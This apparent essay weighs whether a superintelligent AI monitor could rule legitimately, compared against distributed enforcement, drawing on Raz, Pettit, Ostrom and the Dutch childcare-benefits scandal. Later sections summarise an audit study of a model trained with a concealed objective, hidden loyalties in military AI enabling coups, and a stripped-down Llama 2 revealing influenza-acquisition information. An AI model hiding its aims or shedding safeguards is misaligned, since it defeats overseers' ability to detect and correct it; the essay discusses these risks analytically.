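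Consent has only a marginal role in Raz's theory of authority, so nobody would need to vote for the monitor. The monitor could also have authority over the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. This is because Raz thinks people's reasons are facts that don't depend on what they believe, so a man who wants to destroy a city still has a reason not to.

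It is hard to know whether the monitor meets the conditions. Kirby quotes Raz as saying that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", but finds that other parts of Raz's work suggest otherwise. Placani doubts that people can usually know whether an authority is legitimate. They may be unable to compare the value of acting well with the value of deciding for themselves, and the evidence may justify only acting as if the authority were legitimate.

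Even a good record would be weak evidence that the monitor prevents rare disasters. If the chance of a catastrophe without a monitor were 10% over a century, about 99% of decades would still pass without a catastrophe. The monitor could publish details of the plots it had foiled, but people would have to trust its account of what the plotters would have done. The evidence would be better for ordinary crime, since people could see a country's murders fall from, say, 500 a year to 20. Raz's theory therefore supports the monitor's authority least clearly in preventing catastrophes, which is the main reason for building it.

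People also disagree about what they have reason to do. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a society with many different values, people may have reason to obey different experts or none, so no expert has general authority over everyone. A devout Catholic and a secular liberal might each act better with a monitor's guidance, but they would probably want different monitors.

### Knowing best

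The political scientist Robert Dahl used the term "guardianship" for rule by those who supposedly know best, an idea that goes back to Plato. According to Rost, Dahl argued that guardians would need a degree of knowledge and virtue that is practically impossible to achieve, and that no identifiable group has ever shown it. A benevolent superintelligence might have enough of both. If so, this objection applies only to human guardians, and critics of the monitor need an objection that doesn't depend on the guardian's faults.

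In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but calls it a fallacy to infer that they should rule. He made the same objection in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, knows more than her patients, but her right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent.

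Estlund's test is whether the justification for someone's power is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. He excludes views that are crazy or vicious, so a Nazi's objection does not count. But even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine would not justify coercing them.

Most people would probably accept that a superintelligence knew more chemistry than they did, but they would be less likely to agree that it knew how much privacy to give up for safety. Estlund also thinks it is reasonable to suspect that a group of experts shares a bias nobody has yet thought to check for. People could have the same suspicion about an AI, even if it were unbiased.

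The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a better claim to power than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming that democracy was right. Mulligan argues that the test would rule out democracy too, along with every other plausible form of government. This objection is serious because thoughtful people have rejected majority rule.

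Estlund thinks democracy passes the test for legitimate authority because it doesn't require people to agree on who the experts are. He thinks it also needs some tendency to make good decisions, much as a jury needs some tendency to convict the guilty, because fairness alone would equally justify tossing a coin. If a jury has that tendency, its verdict has moral force even when it is wrong, so a jailer who thinks a prisoner is innocent may not simply let him out.

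A monitor could contribute evidence to such a procedure without having any authority itself. Wisconsin's Supreme Court took this approach in 2016 to COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The court let judges consider the scores, accompanied by warnings about their limits, but did not let the scores determine the sentence.

### Reasons and equality

The philosopher John Rawls held that power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could accept. Anyone defending a use of power must rely on public reasons, which don't depend on a particular religion or philosophy. A ban on mass murder would easily meet this standard. But a monitor would also have to decide thousands of more detailed questions, such as how many false positives are acceptable. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that public reasons can settle these, because reasonable people weigh the harms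 differently.

An AI enforcer might also be unable to explain its answers. Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools for inspecting AI might overcome, from incomprehensibility, where people could see all of a machine's reasoning and still not follow it. A diligent citizen can understand a judge's 200-page opinion with enough effort, but might never understand a superintelligence's reasoning. Rost thinks limiting the machine to reasons people can understand would remove its advantage.

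That seems too strong, because a conclusion can be hard to reach but easy to check. A monitor might search billions of records in a way nobody could follow and still lead investigators to a freezer full of smallpox, which experts could test. But if it detained a man because it predicted he would become dangerous in three years, experts might have nothing to test.

Thomas Christiano, a political philosopher, argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. A monitor might do this better than human police in some respects, because it could apply the same rules to a president and a cleaner and publish the results. But according to Rost, even if it treated people equally, they might be unable to tell.

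If nobody commanded the monitor, no human would rule any other, and some people might prefer this to rule by politicians. It is hard to see, though, how the monitor could have a right to rule if it were merely a mechanism. States aren't people either, but their authority supposedly comes from the people they represent.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a future AI could in principle be a person even if it felt nothing. In Rawls's political theory, a person needs only the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of a good life. They don't think current systems qualify. Even if a monitoring AI did qualify, it would be one person among billions, and being a person doesn't give anyone the right to rule others.

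### Non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that a person is unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their life, even if that power is never used. People under a benevolent monitor would therefore not be free unless they controlled it. Sparrow relies on the same idea when he compares the God Machine to a kindly slave master.

Pettit accepts that states must coerce people, and thinks they can do so without dominating anyone if citizens have "equally shared control" over those in power. When existing institutions fall short, citizens can restrict their powers or replace their officials. Rost argues that these remedies do not work when those in power dominate citizens simply by being more capable, because citizens might be unable to use the remedies.

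Defenders of the monitor can reply that it would free many people from domination by other people. A woman controlled by a violent husband, or a shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection, might gain much more freedom than they lost. Pettit also cares about this kind of domination, but he thinks a state must prevent it without dominating people itself.

Lazar explains that some philosophers, unlike Pettit, define freedom as the absence of interference, or of the risk of it. They would have much less to object to in a monitor that was certain never to interfere without good reason. They could agree with Pettit on everything the monitor would do and still disagree with him about whether people under it were free.

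### Courts, central banks and trustees

Democracies already give great power to unelected officials. Judges strike down laws, and central bankers set interest rates. Legislatures allow this because politicians would be tempted to cut rates before an election or ignore an unpopular defendant's rights. A parliament could similarly decide that preventing mass murder was too important to leave to politicians, and give the task to an AI.

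Fiduciary theory offers another justification. The legal philosopher Evan Fox-Decent compares a state to a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. A trustee can act for a child who never chose him, as long as he serves her interests. This reasoning fits a benevolent monitor well, and together with Raz's theory it makes a fairly strong case. A legislature could create the monitor for a limited purpose, and the monitor would serve people's interests better than they could themselves.

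But courts can dismiss a bad trustee, and the other comparisons depend on similar checks. The Bank of England must explain itself in an open letter to the chancellor whenever inflation is more than one percentage point from its 2% target. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, and Parliament can change the bank's mandate. Rost doubts that people could judge a superintelligence's results this way. They would first need to know whether a measure such as "harm prevented" captured what they cared about, and the machine might be the only one able to tell.

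Courts and central banks depend on others to carry out their decisions, whereas a monitoring superintelligence would enforce its own. Alexander Hamilton wrote in 1788 that judges had neither "force nor will" and relied on the executive to enforce their judgments.

The closest human precedent may be the Roman dictator, whom the republic appointed in an emergency for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the office, resolved a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost says dictators showed such restraint because they lived among people who expected them to step down and could punish them if they didn't. The arrangement eventually failed, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

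### Rost's six tests

Rost combines many of these theories by imagining a superintelligence under favourable conditions. It at least tries to do its job, and a constitution limits it to certain tasks, such as watching for threats to humanity's survival. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve it, and must periodically reauthorise it. He then applies six tests, and the arrangement would have to pass all of them.

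| Test | What it requires | Result | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure | New political theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can effectively contest and direct it | Structural failure | New political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure | Better design |
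| Resilience | Government can continue if it fails | Structural failure | Better design |
| Accountability | It explains its actions, answers questions and faces sanctions | Fails for now | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Fails for now | Technical progress |

One structural problem with any version of the arrangement is that a single system creates a single point of failure. Rost thinks several AIs could avoid this by checking one another.

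Subsidiarity fails because the machine's powers would tend to grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the first ones well, and each transfer could be democratic. It might exceed its powers in a crisis and receive approval afterwards. Its task could also overlap with others, as a search for home-made pathogens might overlap with the running of hospitals. Rost suggests limits that an independent body could enforce.

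The European Union shows how weak such limits can be even among humans. If enough national parliaments object that a proposed law should be left to member states, the European Commission must review it but can still proceed. Parliaments first triggered this procedure in 2012, when twelve of them objected to a proposal. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because member governments did not support it.

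The two failures that require new theory arise because the machine is far more capable than the people it governs. Rawls and Pettit both assumed that citizens could understand and challenge those in power. Rost considers the objection that such a machine was bound to fail tests taken from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on these tests. Central banks, for instance, largely pass the test of accountability.

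This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but someone who cares only about results could still reject some of them. Rost also concedes that if the machine's reasoning is merely opaque, technical progress might solve the legitimacy problem.

### Whether people could consent

Another way to authorise the monitor would be a global vote. Stone and Mittelstadt note that valid consent must be informed and voluntary, and that consent is voluntary only if people have reasonable alternatives. Few voters would understand how a superintelligence worked. If all of the world's roughly 6 billion adults voted and 70% said yes, 1.8 billion would have refused.

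Dissenters could not move beyond the AI enforcer's reach. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared such people to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Steingrüber and Baum argue that an AI does not coerce its users if they can easily switch to one with different values. That argument works for shopping assistants but not for an enforcer, which could not stop murderers if they were free to opt out.

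A referendum could still provide democratic authorisation, which doesn't require everyone to agree. Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about this approach for automated systems in general. They argue that democracy reconciles power with equality by giving each citizen equal influence over collective decisions. But someone would have to choose the voting rules first, and Steingrüber and Baum point out that people can reasonably reject those rules too. Counting votes by person could produce the opposite result from counting them by country.

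The monitor might offer to skip the vote because it could predict the result. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story "Franchise", a computer interviews one citizen and works out who should govern. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) discuss real systems that summarise what a group wants, and warn against letting them make binding decisions. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it, because people form their preferences partly by taking part. If so, even a very accurate prediction could not replace the vote.

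Dissenters might also have a duty to consent. Estlund proposes that if it would be morally wrong for someone to refuse an authority, that authority binds them as if they had agreed. If only a monitor could prevent human extinction, refusing it might well be wrong. However, Estlund limits his proposal to authority and says it does not extend to every coercive or invasive act. It could therefore give people a duty to obey the monitor without permitting the monitor to search their homes, and a monitor's work consists largely of such intrusions.

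A vote would also lose force over time. After about 30 years, roughly half of the world's adults would be people who were too young to vote in it. Constitutions bind later generations too, but those generations can usually amend them. Thomas Jefferson thought the power to amend was not enough, and suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years.

Rost's periodic reauthorisation would give each generation a say. But people who had grown up under the monitor might never have seriously considered living without it, especially if it had shaped what they learned. Their approval would be weaker evidence that the monitor deserved renewal than approval from people who remembered the alternative.

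### If people could revoke it and understand it

Suppose the monitor accepted correction, a legislature could dismiss it in practice, and it could explain each decision in terms people could check. Pettit's objection would then largely disappear, provided that citizens had equal control over the legislature. Later generations could change the arrangement, and people could judge whether it met Raz's conditions. The comparisons with trustees and central banks would become much more convincing.

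The monitor would then be a public agency with only the authority the legislature had given it. Estlund's question would remain, but voters could answer it as they do for judges and police chiefs.

Some objections would remain. Under Raz's theory, people would be entitled to make certain choices themselves, even if they chose badly, so the monitor could not take over every area of life. Reasonable people would still disagree about its thresholds, and understanding its explanation would not oblige them to agree with it. A majority could use it against a minority, so the minority would need constitutional rights and a way to appeal. The monitor's success would also tempt legislatures to give it more to do.

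People might also come to depend on the monitor so heavily that they could not safely dismiss it. Suppose that for 30 years it had stopped people from making a cheap weapon, while instructions for making the weapon spread. Parliament could vote to switch the monitor off, but few members would dare to if attacks would burn cities within a week. To keep a real power to revoke the monitor's authority, people would have to maintain other ways of preventing the attacks for as long as it ran.

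## Distributed and contestable enforcement

Many alternatives to a central monitor already partly exist. Some divide enforcement among separate bodies, some let people challenge decisions, and others make dangerous acts harder. Most were designed for ordinary wrongdoing, and it is less clear how well they would work against someone who could destroy a city.

### Enforcement by the people under the rules

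In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gains from adding another cow while all of them share the damage. Elinor Ostrom recalls in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* that Hardin thought the users were trapped and that someone outside had to impose a solution. Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent decades studying communities that had solved the problem themselves.

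One of her examples is the Swiss village of Törbel. Under a rule from 1517, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who did and kept half of each fine, so he had a reason to look for offenders. The cattle owners met every year to discuss the rules and elect their officials.

Ostrom found eight principles that such long-lasting arrangements tended to share. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists them, and several concern enforcement:

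- Monitors are themselves users of the resource, or are at least partly accountable to the users.
- Penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.
- Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
- In larger systems, local bodies work within regional or national ones.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that tested the principles and found good support for them. Much of this evidence comes from case studies, which are better at showing what successful communities have in common than at showing why they succeed.

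Herders can see one another's cows and will meet an offender again, so they can safely punish a first offence lightly. None of this applies to a stranger building a bomb in a garage. Ordinary people do sometimes identify such attackers when the authorities can't. The American bomber Theodore Kaczynski evaded the FBI for 17 years, until newspapers published his manifesto in 1995 and his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing. By then Kaczynski had killed three people and injured 23. If his first bomb had been able to destroy a city, his brother would have identified him too late to prevent it.

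### Peer punishment and central punishment

Laboratory games allow a more direct comparison between punishment by peers and by an authority. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter gave each of four players 20 tokens. Each token a player put into a shared project paid 0.4 tokens to every player. If everyone contributed everything, each player finished with 32 tokens. If one player kept all 20 while the others contributed everything, that player finished with 44 and the others with 24.

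Contributions fell when nobody could punish and rose when players could pay one token to take three from someone else. If the other three players in a group each spend two tokens punishing a free rider, he loses 18 and finishes with 26, so he would have done better to contribute. Players punished free riders even though the groups changed every round and the punishers therefore could not benefit later.

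But peers also punish the wrong people. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In Boston and Melbourne, players seldom punished anyone who had contributed more than they had. Players in Athens and Muscat punished these higher contributors about as heavily as they punished free riders.

A central punisher can avoid such feuds. Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested central punishment with 1,543 Ugandan farmers in *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (2011). Farmers contributed more when one person had the power to punish. They contributed even more when they had elected that person than when a lottery had made the choice, although the person's powers were the same.

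In *Corrupting Cooperation and How Anti-corruption Strategies May Backfire* (2017), Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues let players offer tokens as bribes to the leader who decided on punishments. Contributions to the shared project fell because free riders could pay the leader not to punish them. Making the leader's conduct public helped in some versions of the game, but it made matters worse when the leader had little power to punish and the project had low returns, possibly because players learned how common bribery was.

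These games involve small sums and last an hour or two, but their results do not support the idea that peers always enforce norms better than an authority. The results favour an authority that people choose and that free riders cannot bribe. An AI enforcer might have no use for a bribe, but its commander would, and could exempt those who paid from monitoring.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, apply the idea of divided authority to AI. They treat some advanced systems as a fourth holder of power, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and want institutions that let each check the others. They acknowledge that their proposal assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy. The proposal would offer much less protection in a country whose government already controls the courts and the AI companies.

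### Watching in both directions

The novelist and physicist David Brin proposed a different check in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagines two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin expected cameras to spread no matter what people did, so he thought it more realistic to demand this reciprocal transparency than to hope for secrecy.

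Distributed enforcement can work. After George Floyd died in Minneapolis in May 2020, the police first announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". But a 17-year-old bystander, Darnella Frazier, had filmed an officer kneeling on his neck for about nine minutes. The next year a jury convicted the officer of murder.

The main weakness of mutual surveillance, as the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), is that information is worth more to whoever already has more power. A police officer who learns a driver's name can search for warrants and make an arrest, while a driver who learns the officer's name can do little except complain. Frazier's video mattered because a prosecutor and a jury could act on it. In a dictatorship, citizens might watch the secret police and still be unable to stop them.

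Full transparency would also expose people who have good reason to hide, such as a woman who has left a violent husband. It would do little to prevent mass destruction, and it could show attackers where the defences were weak. A safer version would make only the enforcers' records public, such as how many searches each officer made, who approved them and how many led to a wrongful arrest. Courts and journalists could learn a lot from these records, which would be of little use to plotters.

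### Rights against automated decisions

Someone harmed by a mistaken decision also needs contestability, the practical ability to challenge the decision and have it changed. Abiri argues that this requires accessible ways to object, impartial review and effective redress, which should correct the faulty rule as well as the individual result. People need to be told about the decision and the reasons for it, and to reach a human who can reverse it. They may also need the penalty delayed until the appeal is over.

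The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is a good test of these rights, because parents had several of them on paper. The state paid part of the cost of childcare, and parents paid the rest. For years, the tax authority reclaimed the whole benefit from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share. If childcare cost €12,000 a year, the state paid €10,000, and a mother could prove that she had paid only €1,500 of her €2,000 share, she could have to repay the full €10,000.

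From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to help select childcare benefit applications for checks. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model took into account whether applicants were Dutch citizens. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores, but the system did not show why it had flagged a particular family, so they could not assess its reasons.

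Many parents learned they were under suspicion only when the payments stopped or a bill arrived, and officials often failed to tell them which document was missing. In one fraud investigation in 2014, the authority stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same childminding agency, before establishing that any of them had done wrong. It also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it had labelled as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

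Appeals often failed too. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed smaller repayments. It later admitted that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. By then some families had lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

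Although the algorithm selected many of the families, people chose the rule that ruined them, and a more accurate model would have left that rule in place. The separation of powers also failed to protect the parents for many years, because ministers, officials and judges all made the same mistake. The parents eventually won because a lawyer, two journalists, two members of parliament, the national ombudsman and others could keep pressing the case. If a single enforcer had also controlled the courts and the press, the parents would have had no one else to turn to.

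Suspending the penalty during appeals would have prevented much of the damage, but it would also have cost taxpayers money. Suppose that 100 families each receive €800 a month, 30 of them are innocent, and appeals take 18 months. Stopping payments immediately deprives the innocent families of a total of €432,000. Continuing to pay gives the 70 guilty families about €1 million, and if the state recovers half of it, taxpayers lose €504,000. The case for suspension depends on the fact that a family can lose its home over a sum that is negligible to the state.

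Police have to stop a suspected bomber before a court can consider the evidence, so the review has to follow quickly. British police can hold a terrorism suspect for 48 hours before they need a court's permission, and for no more than 14 days without charge. An automated system that blocked someone's purchases or movements could work the same way, with the block ending unless a court confirmed it in time.

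### European law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act bans some practices a central monitor might use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, predicting individuals' crimes, indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or CCTV, and live biometric identification by police in public places. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

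These bans have limits and exceptions. The ban on predicting crimes covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may use live face recognition to prevent an imminent terrorist attack or to find suspects in certain serious crimes, normally with permission from a court or an independent authority. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security. The Act would therefore restrict a monitor for ordinary crime more than one that looked only for people planning mass destruction.

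Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that this right applies even if a human made the final decision. The older right in the EU's data protection law covers only solely automated decisions. The Dutch parents might have used Article 86 to discover that their nationality had counted against them, though an explanation alone would not have cancelled their debts.

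The right formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but people may not be able to use it yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and policing. Article 86 depends on that classification, and the regulation has no provision for the meantime. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many of their older systems comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

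AI could also make such rights easier to use. Kolt expects AI agents to bring claims in court, and a similar agent could help a parent find the relevant rule and write an objection. But if a government automates its accusations and citizens automate their appeals, human reviewers will need either much more time or a limit on how many penalties the government can issue.

### Rules inside AI systems

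A right of appeal helps after a decision, but AI systems could also refuse to carry out unlawful orders in the first place. Kolt and colleagues suggest designing AI to obey the rules that would apply to a human in the same position, even though the law does not treat AI as a person. They prefer law to rules written by AI companies because, in a democracy, law comes from a public process that voters can influence.

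They describe obedience to the law as a "lower bound", and it has clear limits. A law-abiding AI could still help government agencies search phone location data bought without a warrant. A ruler who controls the legislature could legalise much worse. Many crimes also depend on intent, a concept lawyers developed for humans that may not fit AI.

Some developers have therefore added rules about power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude observes that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed the cooperation of many others. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains subject to courts and elections, and is acting openly. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models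 should behave, rules out their use for persecution or mass surveillance. A model that followed this rule strictly could not monitor the whole population.

Such rules could restore part of the check that a ruler removes by replacing soldiers and officials with machines. They do not require an AI to take control. Anthropic wants Claude to act as a conscientious objector, which means declining to help without sabotaging the work or resisting shutdown. An AI enforcer that behaved this way could refuse to arrest an opposition leader and still let its overseers turn it off.

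But the company that writes the rules can change them, and Anthropic says its constitution does not fully cover some models built for specialised uses. Users can also remove safeguards from models they can download and modify. Nielsen describes an experiment by Kevin Esvelt's group in which participants tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version of Meta's Llama 2 usually refused to help, while a version with its safeguards removed gave some participants nearly all the key information. They could have found this information in other ways, though perhaps more slowly.

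Forethought recommends that auditors examine a model's training data and code, as well as the model itself, to find out whether it is secretly following other rules. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) supports this advice. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could exchange messages with the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, failed. Auditors may need much more access than companies usually give outsiders, and a far more capable model might hide its aims better.

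Forethought also wants governments to buy critical AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI would not affect every system. This protection is limited, because coups have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions. If four companies each supplied a quarter of an army's robots, one company's robots could be enough to take the capital while the rest waited for orders. Forethought therefore adds that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.

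### Defences and dangerous materials

These measures restrain enforcers but do little to stop a determined attacker. Defensive technology does more, and most of it works without identifying the attacker. If each person infected with an engineered virus infects three others, a single case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of transmission. If cleaner indoor air and better masks cut transmission by 70%, each case leads to 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out.

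Whether an invention is catastrophic therefore depends partly on what already exists when it appears. Nielsen notes that a pathogen that devastates one population may hardly affect an immune one. This is a reason to develop protections early, but he doubts that markets will supply enough of them. Airlines quickly stopped buying the Comet, the first jet airliner, after several crashes because the danger to passengers was obvious. But few customers will pay for protection against a pandemic that may never come, so governments would probably have to fund most of it.

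Controlling materials can also replace much surveillance. Because nuclear bombs need scarce materials, inspectors can concentrate on the places that make or store those materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 1,300 such facilities and other locations, far fewer targets than if it had to watch all 8 billion people. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency has since gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

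The treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals is a more encouraging example. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Nobody had to monitor individuals, and no single government could hide the evidence. However, slow enforcement was tolerable in this case because the ozone layer could survive a few years of violations.

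Records of purchases are useful only if someone follows them up. In late 2010, months before Breivik's attacks, Norway's security service received his name in a customs tip about people who had bought chemicals from a Polish company, but it did not pursue the lead. The official commission concluded that the service could have become aware of him beforehand, but found no grounds for saying that it could and should have prevented the attacks. A better-run service might have done more with the tip without monitoring anyone else.

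### If one attacker is enough

The main objection to distributed enforcement is that if one undetected person can destroy a city, a patchwork of local enforcers, appeals and material controls may fail where a central monitor would succeed. An attacker can hide in any gap between agencies, and a single country that refuses to cooperate could endanger all the others.

Several safeguards together can stop more attacks than any one of them alone. Suppose that 8,000 people attempt an attack and that material controls, screening by suppliers, tips from acquaintances and ordinary policing would each stop 70% of them. If the four work independently, about 65 attackers get through, compared with 80 for a monitor that stops 99%. In practice the four are not fully independent, because someone careful enough to avoid one is likely to avoid the others. If 5% of the attackers could evade all four, more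 than 450 would get through. A central monitor has a similar weakness, since anyone who discovers a gap in its coverage can exploit it everywhere.

Neither arrangement would be enough if a single successful attempt could end civilisation, because both would fail to stop dozens of people. Better defences would help under either arrangement without giving anyone new power over the population.

Uncooperative countries are harder to deal with. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to pass and enforce laws to stop terrorists from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This resembles Ostrom's nested institutions, since each state enforces a common rule separately. Many states have been slow to comply, which is tolerable while the weapons need rare materials or skills. If anyone could make such a weapon at home, Bostrom would be right that other states could not accept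 these gaps in enforcement.

The choice therefore depends on the size of the threat and on the danger each arrangement creates. Suppose that a central monitor averts 80% of the risk from individual attackers over a century but has a 3% chance of causing an equally bad and irreversible disaster itself. A patchwork averts only 60% of the risk, with a 0.5% chance of causing such a disaster. These figures are invented, but they show how the answer can change:

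| Risk from individual attackers without either | Total risk with a central monitor | Total risk with a patchwork |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2.5% |
| 12.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 11% | 16.5% |

The monitor is better than the patchwork only above 12.5%. If the weapon needed just household materials, the patchwork might avert only 20% of the risk, and the threshold would fall to about 4%.

Bostrom warns that a government might have too little notice to switch from distributed enforcement to a centralised monitoring system. Governments could prepare by planning emergency powers that expire automatically and by storing records separately, to be combined only by court order. They would still respond more slowly than a monitor that was already running, but anyone who wanted to misuse the system would first have to persuade several other people to help build it.
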